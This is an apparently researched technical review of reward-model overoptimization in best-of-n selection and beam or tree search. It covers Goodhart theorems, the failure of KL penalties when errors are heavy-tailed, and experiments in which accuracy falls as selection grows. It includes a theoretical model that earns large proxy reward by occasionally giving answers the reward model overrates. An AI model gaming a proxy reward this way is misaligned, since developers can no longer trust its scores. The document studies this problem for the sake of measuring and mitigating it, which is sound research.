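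Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. Their theorem concerns a procedure that picks at random among all answers scoring above a threshold t, which is similar to best-of-n but not identical. They assume that:

- error and true quality are independent, and quality has a finite average;
- the error is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it;
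- very large errors are much more common than very high quality, by a factor that grows faster than t.

As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted answers then returns to that of unselected answers. If the errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

The theorem also applies to log-normal errors, which are subexponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied these errors, and their numerical calculations suggested that quality rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they could not prove it. If the second rise is real, the theorem implies that it is temporary, because quality must eventually return to the unselected average.

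Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post by two of them, one reader objected that a return to the starting level of quality is hardly a catastrophe. The two replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses an old skill when it learns a new one. They also pointed out that quality cannot drop below the unselected average as long as errors are independent of quality.

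The same is true of best-of-n. If every answer draws its error from the same distribution, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one, so selection can't favour bad answers. In the first section's worked example, true quality fell from 0.495 at n = 1 to 0.362 at n = 100 only because the large errors all belonged to worthless answers.

### Why a KL penalty does not solve the problem

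Developers who train a model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the model away from answers that the reward model misjudges. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In such cases, for any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit.

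The proof uses a model that produces extreme scores slightly more often than the original. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3), so the original model exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion answers. A new model exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats. The divergence is small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old over the new model's answers, and that logarithm is far from zero for only 0.1% of them. If the new model instead exceeds a million once in 100,000 answers, the average score rises by the same amount and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats.

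True quality barely changes in either case if quality itself has a light tail. The model gets an enormous proxy reward by giving its usual answers and, very occasionally, one that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that such models exist. Training might instead find a model whose KL divergence and true quality both grow.

Best-of-n can do this only with a very large n, because it never returns an answer more than n times as often as the model generates it. To exceed 10,000 once in 1,000 answers, it would need about a billion samples per answer, which corresponds to a KL divergence of nearly 20 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the change in probability itself instead of its logarithm. It is about a million for the model that exceeds 10,000, so a penalty based on it would be hard to evade in this way. A comment on *When is Goodhart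 catastrophic* points to a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses this divergence to limit the gap between proxy and true reward.

### Heavy tails probably did not cause the measured falls

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

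They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average and diverge from the chat model by 13 nats. They searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences and measured scores rather than errors, but they found no sign of heavy tails.

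If the errors in the 2022 experiment had been light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors were probably not independent, because features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make an answer worse. They mention two other possibilities: a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. Dependence is the more convincing explanation, since Gao and colleagues mean the same thing by extremal Goodhart. The condition of Yano and colleagues also describes dependence, since a larger spread of scores among wrong answers means that the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right.

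Once errors depend on quality, even reassuring properties offer little protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error at all. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. If every answer had such errors, quality would grow without limit as selection became stricter. Removing the errors from the best answers puts a ceiling on it, because mediocre answers with lucky errors now crowd them out. (The paper gives the limit as 0, the unselected average. It is actually 1, because the mediocre answers nearest to 1 need the smallest errors.)

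El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average quality falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. Worse answers have heavier-tailed errors, so as scores rise, the answers that reach them get worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent altogether, and finds that the relationship between them matters as well as the tails. In one of its examples, quality averages 1 overall, but only 0.2 among answers with an error of 10 and 0.02 among those with an error of 100.

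### A heavy tail can be harmless

A heavy tail in the proxy scores would be a convenient warning sign, since anyone running best-of-n can see the scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) treat it as one. They analyse an upper limit on how much true reward a selection rule can lose, and conclude that picking the top score is suitable when the score distribution has a light tail and that heavy tails call for more caution.

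Their scores have a fixed maximum of 1, so they use "heavy tail" in an unusual sense, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. They describe the tail with a number κ, where a fraction u^(1/κ) of answers score within u of the maximum. With κ = 5, 63% of answers score above 0.9, and with κ = 0.2, only one in 100,000 does.

Yano and colleagues object to judging best-of-n by the tail of all the scores combined, because a heavy tail does no harm if it consists of right answers. Suppose that half the answers are right, that a right answer scores above x with probability x^(−2), and that a wrong one does so with probability x^(−3). Right answers then outnumber wrong ones by 10 to 1 among scores above 10 and by 100 to 1 among scores above 100, so best-of-n approaches 100% accuracy as n grows. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues is consistent with this because it assumes that errors are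 independent of quality and have a heavier tail than quality. Under those assumptions, the scores of right and wrong answers have the same heavy tail, shifted by a constant, and accuracy returns to that of a single sample.

If the right and wrong answers in this example swap score distributions, accuracy falls towards zero instead. But the combined distribution of scores stays the same, because half the answers are right in both cases. No method that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases without a further assumption. The stopping rule that Yano and colleagues propose assumes that the group of answers with the higher average score contains the right ones.

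## Does the fall appear with recent reward models?

If scores follow normal distributions, accuracy must eventually fall on any question where wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores. The fall can begin at five samples or at more samples than anyone will ever draw. In the largest recent test, average accuracy was still rising slowly at 8,192 samples, although accuracy fell on some questions. The clearest falls in average quality come from an experiment with much smaller reward models.

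### Six reward models and 29 million answers

Yano and colleagues used answers that Brown and colleagues had generated to study repeated sampling. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that attempted it. The problems cover competition mathematics (MATH), grade-school word problems (GSM8K), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and programming (CodeContests). The researchers scored every answer with six reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Four are from Skywork, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the sixth is RAMO. For each sample size n, the researchers drew n of the 10,000 answers, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

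The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were right, for four of the six reward models. The last three columns cover only the questions on which overoptimization occurred.

| Reward model | All questions, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Affected questions, n = 32 | Affected, n = 1,024 | Affected, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 3.7 |
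| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 5.7 |

Across all questions, accuracy rose at every doubling of n with all four reward models, but using 256 times as many samples raised it by only 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points. Yano and colleagues also plot three settings separately: Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the same model on GSM8K, and Pythia-12B, an older and weaker model, on MATH. In these plots, coverage climbs quickly, while best-of-n accuracy often climbs more slowly, levels off or declines, depending on the reward model. They report that overoptimization was particularly frequent with RAMO, which is not in the table.

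Accuracy falls steeply on the affected questions, but the researchers selected those questions because accuracy fell on them. The columns therefore show how severe the fall can be but not how common it is, and we cannot calculate the size of the affected group from the averages.

Most of the fall also comes late. With the three Skywork models, accuracy on the affected questions barely changed between 32 and 1,024 samples, and with all four models the largest drop came in the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192. A draw of 8,192 uses most of the 10,000 answers in a question's pool. If draws contain no repeats, the highest-scoring answer appears in 41% of draws of 4,096 and 82% of draws of 8,192. One overrated answer can therefore cause much of the late drop on its question. The reward model did misjudge that answer, but a fresh set of 10,000 might not have contained one like it.

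### What the score distributions predict

Yano and colleagues also report the mean and variance of the six reward models' scores in each of the three settings they plot, giving 18 combinations. Right answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions were Skywork's 4B model on MATH. The next table shows the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. The last column applies the previous section's formula to these figures to calculate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one.

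| Reward model | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Variance, right | Variance, wrong | Estimated crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO 8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Allen Institute 8B | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 70 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | 25,000 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | 1 million |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | none |

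The estimated crossovers are very rough, because the formula applies to a single question but the inputs are rounded figures for a whole benchmark. Even so, five of these reward models meet the same condition for an eventual fall, and their estimated crossovers range from 4 samples to about a million.

The gap between the variances also depends on the questions and on the model answering them. On GSM8K, wrong answers had roughly three times the variance of right answers for five of the six reward models. For Pythia-12B on MATH, the two variances were within about 15% of each other for every reward model except RAMO, which had a ratio of 1.9.

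When Yano and colleagues looked at each question separately, 71% of cases met the condition for accuracy that rises and then falls, 10% met the condition for a steady fall, and 1% met the condition for a fall followed by a rise. Subtracting these shares leaves about 18% for a steady rise. If these conditions were a reliable guide at practical budgets, accuracy would be falling toward zero in four out of five cases, but average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples.

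Late crossovers could explain part of this discrepancy, and the assumption that scores are normally distributed may explain another part. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the four reward models with the earliest estimated crossovers all had scores skewed towards the low end, for both right and wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers' extra variance then comes from answers with very low scores, which are never selected, so variance is a poor guide to which group has the highest scores. In the Pythia-12B setting, the wrong answers' scores from Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model passed a statistical test for a normal distribution on only 9% of problems, and for a skewed normal distribution on 41%.

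### Small reward models trained on noisy preferences

Khalaf and colleagues did see average quality peak and then fall in a small-scale version of the 2022 experiment. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 everyday requests. The gold reward model was AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences. The proxies were Pythia models with only 44 million parameters, about one-fortieth the size of the smallest reward model Yano and colleagues tested.

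The researchers trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers, labelled according to the gold scores. In half of the runs, they added 25% random label noise to imitate disagreement among human labellers, which was close to that rate in the 2020 summarization project. They used four random seeds for each combination, which produced 32 proxies. Each proxy scored all 12,600 answers to 800 of the requests.

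The gold score sometimes peaked and then fell even without label noise. This pattern was more pronounced with noise, and more apparent when the proxy had less training data. In other runs, the gold score fell from the first extra sample, so the best choice was not to select at all. In still others, it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate values of n, then rose suddenly at high ones. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" but do not explain it. They also do not report how many of the 32 runs followed each pattern.

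A rise and fall in quality became less common with more training data, but this may be partly because the initial rise disappeared. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may give a deceptive early gain, while the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear at once, so quality declines from the start. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the 2022 results, where more data raised the gold score.

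The experiment shows that overoptimization still occurs under the conditions of the early work, with a small proxy, a gold reward model in place of people, and thousands of samples. It gives little evidence of whether the same happens with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preferences.

### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

Best-of-n can do little better than majority voting, or even worse, well before accuracy falls. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared it with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples. They used four open models to answer 500 MATH problems and four reward models to select among ten samples. For most of the answering models, best-of-n beat voting by less than five points. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-n did worse than voting no matter which reward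 model made the selection.

They then sorted the problems by difficulty, using ten sampled answers to each. Problems with more than eight right answers counted as easiest, and those with at most one counted as hardest. With 32 samples, best-of-n did worse than voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. It also held when they used MATH's own difficulty ratings, so measuring difficulty with the model's own answers did not cause it.

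On an easy problem, most samples give the right answer, so majority voting almost always succeeds. When a reward model picks a different answer from the majority, that answer is usually wrong. On a hard problem, the right answer is often in the minority, in which case a reward model can still pick it but voting cannot.

Li and colleagues describe this as reward models harming performance on simple questions, but the harm is relative to voting. Their main comparison covers two answering models, three benchmarks and two reward models. Best-of-32 beat a single answer in all 12 combinations but did worse than voting in two. The larger shortfall was for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, with a reward model that scores only the finished answer: a single answer was right 38% of the time, best-of-32 47% and voting 57%. The average therefore shows no overoptimization in the strict sense at that budget, only a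 disappointing gain from using 32 samples.

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples, while coverage kept rising. Li and colleagues found that the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often as n grew, and more so with reward models than with voting. Since accuracy stayed roughly level, changes from wrong to right must have nearly balanced these.

The top-scoring wrong solution usually had a rare final answer, one that fewer than five of the samples reached for most problems. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from a limited set of paired examples and generalize badly to unusual answers, which turn up more often as n grows. The pattern fits that explanation but does not establish it, because if most wrong samples end in rare answers, a scorer that chose among them at random would also usually choose a rare one.

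Their temperature experiment is better evidence. Best-of-n accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while coverage and voting accuracy were stable until the temperature passed 0.9. The samples still included right answers, so the reward model must have become worse at picking them out. The wrong answers had also become more scattered. Raising the temperature to get more from each extra sample may therefore reduce accuracy in the selection step. Li and colleagues saw similar problems in tree search, which the next section covers.

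### The same score on two benchmarks

A score that selects well on one kind of question can select badly on another. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, which combines the outputs of many imperfect judges and reward models into one score. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated 100 answers to each question in two benchmarks, MATH-500 (the 500 MATH problems that Li and colleagues used) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

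On MATH-500, returning the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time for n between 4 and 64. Having language-model judges accept or reject each answer, then returning one of the accepted answers at random, was right about 81% of the time. The judges did better on GPQA, where a single call to a randomly chosen judge for each answer gave 46% to 49%, compared with about 43% for the highest Weaver score.

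Both results are possible because, at large n, top-score selection depends only on the answers with the very highest scores. Those answers were evidently a good choice on MATH-500 and a poor one on GPQA. The 43% accuracy on GPQA is low, but Iyengar does not report that accuracy fell as n grew.

Top-score selection also worked well for software agents. Iyengar used 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 real programming issues from SWE-Bench Verified, and had a language model estimate the probability that each fix was correct. With 2 to 16 attempts per issue, submitting the fix with the highest estimate resolved more issues than accepting any fix whose estimate exceeded a threshold, at every threshold Iyengar tried.

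### Fifty checks for every answer

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). The paper used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, both to answer questions and to check the answers. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question, then judged each one 50 times as correct or incorrect. A solution's score was the average of its verdicts. When several solutions scored within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs, and the one that won the most comparisons became the final answer.

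| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote of 200 | Best of 200 by self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

These counts of correct answers come from single runs, because the experiment was expensive. The lead over voting on MATH is only seven questions and could be luck, but the lead on LiveBench Reasoning is much larger. To see how accuracy changed with n, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets from the same solutions and verdicts, leaving out the pairwise comparisons. Accuracy improved most when they increased the numbers of both solutions and checks, and it had not levelled off at the largest budget.

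More samples raise coverage, which could hide a decline in the model's ability to choose. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where at least one sampled solution was right but voting chose a wrong answer. With the number of checks fixed, accuracy on these questions also rose with the number of solutions, an effect they call *implicit scaling*. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also written clearly and rigorously, which makes it easier to recognize as correct.

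One AIME problem shows how much a good verifier can add. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and one gave the right answer, 601. The verifier scored the correct solution at 98%, the highest-scoring wrong answer, 6, at 76%, and the solutions that gave 1 at 36% or less. Li and colleagues found that reward models tend to overrate rare wrong answers, but any method that distrusts rare answers would probably have missed the correct one here.

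### Why the results differ

The reward models in the other experiments read a solution once and output a number, while Gemini could reason about a solution before each verdict, and averaging 50 verdicts removed much of the randomness. With a single accept-or-reject verdict, Gemini could easily have accepted both the 76% solution and the 98% one. Averaging does not correct a mistake that Gemini makes every time, so the results also depend on Gemini judging these questions well. Zhao and colleagues found that its checking improved when it compared solutions with one another, or first rewrote them in the style of a formal proof.

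Checking solutions this thoroughly takes a lot of compute. With 200 solutions and 50 checks each, every question needs 10,000 verification calls before any pairwise comparisons, while a reward model would need only 200 calls.

Zhao and colleagues also used a smaller sampling budget than Yano and colleagues. Best-of-200 reaches a KL divergence of only 4.3 nats, compared with 8.0 for best-of-8,192. In the 2021 arithmetic experiment, accuracy peaked at 400 samples, so a run that stopped at 200 would have shown only improvement there too. The results of Zhao and colleagues therefore rule out a fall on these benchmarks within 200 samples, but one could still appear at larger budgets.

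No experiment here changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A useful test would score the 10,000-answer collection with both a reward model and a repeatedly consulted judge, then compare the two curves up to the same n.

### Quality without an answer key

The results for large reward models come almost entirely from questions with an answer key or a set of tests. Of these experiments, only Khalaf and colleagues' tracks quality on open-ended requests, where overoptimization might take the form of flattery or padding. It uses proxy reward models with 44 million parameters and a gold reward model as the judge.

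None of the five works asked people to judge the selected answers. The 2020 summarization project did, for up to 2,048 samples, but it used the models of the time. Repeating it with a current reward model would require many generated answers but not many human judgements, because people would read only the selected answers. Testing ten values of n on 500 requests would take 5,000 judgements, fewer than the smallest set Khalaf and colleagues used to train a proxy.

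The answering models are old too. Yano and colleagues used answers collected in 2024, and none of the selection experiments used an answering model released in 2026. Stronger models could move the turning point in either direction. On MATH, five of the six reward models gave a higher ratio of wrong-answer variance to right-answer variance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct than for the weaker Pythia-12B. If that pattern continued, stronger models would meet the condition for a fall more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

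## Does widening a beam or tree search also lower accuracy?

Beam search and tree search score partial solutions, so they select many times during a run instead of once at the end. Widening such a search can lower accuracy, depending on the evaluator. In the most direct test, accuracy stayed flat or fell when the search relied on the language model's own confidence, but rose when it relied on a process reward model. In other experiments, accuracy kept rising as the search grew, but independent sampling overtook it.

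### Selecting at every step

The breadth of a beam search depends on the beam width, which is the number of partial solutions it keeps at each step, and the number of continuations it generates from each one. With a width of 4 and four continuations each, it generates 16 candidates at every step and keeps the best 4.

Early selection can save a lot of work. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 37% of the time. A search that generates four candidates for each step and always recognizes a right one if there is one succeeds 98% of the time, for about the same amount of generated text. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar, 2024) helped make this kind of search a standard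 way to use test-time compute.

An imperfect evaluator can instead discard every *viable* partial solution (one that can still lead to the right answer). The search cannot recover, because all later candidates descend from the ones it kept. If 3% of selections go wrong in this way, a viable solution survives ten steps 74% of the time and 24 steps only 48% of the time. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that small risks at individual steps compound like this over a long solution.

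### One search, two scorers

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested beam widths of 1 to 4 on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search generated k continuations of each of the k partial solutions, giving k² candidates. At width 1, the model wrote one solution with no selection.

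They ran the same search with two scorers. One was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. The search favoured low perplexity, so it kept the partial solutions that were most likely under the answering model. The other was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which estimated the probability that the latest step was correct.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects and three random seeds.

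| Scorer and model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Process reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Process reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Process reward model, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

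When perplexity guided the search, widening the beam did not improve Qwen's accuracy, and it lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the process reward model, a wider beam raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral.

The losses are less certain than the gains. Llama's score has a standard error of 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4. If the errors are independent, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's is about 1.2. Each gain with the process reward model is about two. These standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, which affect every width alike, so a comparison on matched questions would be more precise. Dalal and colleagues do not report one.

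### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model of one selection. A candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is right, and its true quality is higher than that of the wrong ones by Δ.

The right candidate has only one draw of noise, so on average its score equals its quality. The best wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which adds roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)) to its score. The two are level when

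Δ = σ√(2 log(n − 1))

and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

If the gap equals the noise, the limit is about 2.6 candidates. It rises to 16 at a gap-to-noise ratio of 2.33 and to 91 at a ratio of 3. The number of candidates in this experiment is the square of the beam width, so these limits allow widths of 1, 4 and 9. A modest improvement in the scorer could therefore allow a much wider search.

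As in the earlier crossover estimate, the approximation overstates the maximum, so the limit is too strict. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, while the true average is 1.74σ. At a ratio of 2.33, the average best wrong score catches up only when there are about 60 wrong candidates, not 15.

The assumption of a single right candidate matters more. If the pool grows from 4 to 64 candidates and still contains only one right one, its share falls from 25% to under 2%. Any imperfect scorer will then pick it less often, but the cause is a worse pool. The table shows the calculated chances of picking the right candidate when the gap equals the noise.

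| Candidates | One right: a random pick is right | One right: the top score is right | A quarter right: the top score is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 67% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 11% | 78% |

Every row has more candidates than the formula's limit of 2.6, yet picking the top-scoring candidate always beats picking at random. When the number of correct candidates grows in proportion to the pool, accuracy rises.

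This holds for any positive gap, for the same reason that equal normal noise doesn't lower accuracy in best-of-n. Joo and Klabjan's model allows several viable candidates. If viable and non-viable candidates increase in proportion and have the same noise and no systematic bias, the paper's lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks towards zero.

Real pools may lie between these two cases. Each continuation is sampled separately from the model, so sampling more should produce more correct candidates. But if only one partial solution in the beam is viable, adding more poor ones lowers the share of viable candidates in the pool.

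Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their model is pessimistic. They note that having several right candidates would improve the odds, and that a beam loses the right candidate only if enough wrong ones outscore it to take every place. With a beam of width 4, one right candidate among 16, and a gap equal to the noise, the right candidate scores highest 26% of the time but is among the four kept 61% of the time.

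### What could explain the losses with perplexity?

If noise that affects right and wrong candidates equally cannot lower accuracy while the proportion of right candidates in the pool stays the same, something else must explain the losses. Some of the drop may be chance, and the rest probably comes from scoring errors that favour wrong answers, as in best-of-n. Perplexity rewards predictable text, and Dalal and colleagues suspect that it selects steps that are fluent but wrong.

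Mistral's accuracy on high-school biology dropped from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In one question, a path to the wrong answer outscored a path to the right one by 0.009. Across 2,770 selections in this subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart 44% of the time.

They also collected 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 but incorrectly at width 4. The wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity. But a wider search looks for better scores, so it would usually find them whether its answer was right or wrong. A fair test would also examine the questions that changed from wrong to right.

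The experiment cannot confirm the formula either, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap or the noise. They inferred the width limits, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, from the accuracy curves, so those curves cannot independently test the formula. All three models did best with the process reward model at width 4, the widest beam tried, where a single subject and seed took about a week on one A100 graphics processor. It remains unknown whether accuracy would peak with this reward model, and if so, at what width.

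### Search that wins early and loses later

More often, search gains less from a large budget than independent sampling does. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. They guided the search with either a process reward model or an outcome value model, which estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

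The experiments compared the coverage of a beam search that finished b solutions with that of b independent attempts. On GSM8K with the process reward model, search was more than 20 points ahead at one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with the outcome value model, independent sampling overtook search at four solutions.

The next table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with search minus its coverage with independent sampling, in percentage points. MATH has five difficulty levels, and level 5 is the hardest.

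| Evaluator and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At one solution, search helped most on problems of medium difficulty, which Yu and colleagues say agrees with the 2024 results of Snell and colleagues. At 32 solutions, it lowered accuracy at every difficulty level, generally most on the harder problems, where early guidance should be most useful. Leaving the tested level out of the training data made the loss larger, increasing it from 23.9 to 32.8 points for the outcome value model on level 5 problems.

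Coverage counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is right, so these losses mean that the search produced no right answer, not that it chose badly among finished ones. The 32 finished solutions from a beam search may share an early mistake, whereas independent attempts can each start differently.

The comparison also favors search because search used more computation. At every step, it generated eight candidates for each place in the beam, so finishing 32 solutions took far more generation than 32 independent attempts. With equal computation, independent sampling would probably have caught up sooner.

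To find where searches lost the right answer, Yu and colleagues took partial solutions from searches with 64 candidates and a beam width of 8, and completed each one several times. They counted a partial solution as viable if any completion reached the right answer. Across the benchmarks and models, 77% to 89% of failed searches generated one or more viable candidates and then discarded them all. In the rest, the model generated no viable candidate at some step.

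Those percentages probably overstate the evaluator's mistakes. On MATH, a partial solution counted as viable if only one of 16 completions was right, even by luck. An evaluator that discarded such a solution for one more likely to succeed would have chosen sensibly. Even so, selection was clearly a major source of failure.

### More candidates or more survivors?

Widening the beam and generating more candidates have different effects. Dalal and colleagues increased both together, so their experiment cannot separate the two. Yu and colleagues also kept the beam width at 8 and increased only the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it declined.

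At the first step, the search generated up to 256 candidates and succeeded if it kept at least one viable one. A perfect evaluator would have succeeded on more problems as the pool grew. The real evaluators improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap to a perfect evaluator, but a considerable gap remained at a beam width of 16, the widest tested.

This fits Joo and Klabjan's analysis. A beam of width w loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them all, so at width 1 a single overrated candidate can be enough. A wider beam therefore protects viable candidates at each step, although the remaining risk still accumulates over the solution. At the extreme, a beam that keeps every candidate and extends each one once is the same as independent sampling, and the evaluator affects only the final choice.

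The benefit of extra candidates also depends on the process reward model's training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes beam searches in which Qwen3-1.7B generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each partial solution, with the beam width fixed at 4. Results varied more with the number of continuations when the process reward model had learned from automatically generated step labels than when it had learned by the paper's own method.

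Widening a search can raise accuracy but still leave it further behind reranking with the same budget. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On 1,319 GSM8K problems, guiding generation with a process reward model raised accuracy from 41.6% with one candidate to 65.2% with eight and 70.0% with 32. Generating complete answers and then reranking them reached 75.1% with eight and 82.7% with 32. The guided search did not overoptimize in the strict sense, since its accuracy was higher with 32 candidates than with eight, but the gap between the two methods grew from about 10 points to 13.

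### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches it has rarely visited, so an early low score is less likely to rule out a branch permanently. It builds a tree of partial solutions over many rounds, called rollouts. In each rollout, it chooses a branch, favoring those with high scores and few visits, then extends it and updates the scores along the path. The tree's width is the number of continuations at each point.

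Li and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH peaked at a tree width of 5 and fell in wider trees. Trees with a maximum depth of 3 or 5 did better than deeper ones, and a very strong preference for unexplored branches also lowered accuracy. They conclude that reward models become less reliable when the search visits too many different partial solutions.

The number of rollouts had less effect. For Qwen2.5-3B with a reward model that scores finished answers, accuracy was 64% with 16 rollouts, 65% with 32, 67% with 64 and 65% with 128. Differences this small could easily be chance on a few hundred problems, so accuracy is better described as leveling off than as peaking at 64 rollouts. As with best-of-n, picking the tree's highest-scoring answer did worse than a majority vote on the easiest problems.

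Whether beam search beat best-of-n depended on the answering model. In a single run on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B, beam search reached 73%, against 61% for best-of-32 with a process reward model. Averaged over five runs, the gap narrowed to 70% against 65%. With Llama-3.1-8B, beam search scored lower, at 56% against 62%. Beam search also generated more than twice as many tokens per problem on MATH, about 27,000 against 11,600.

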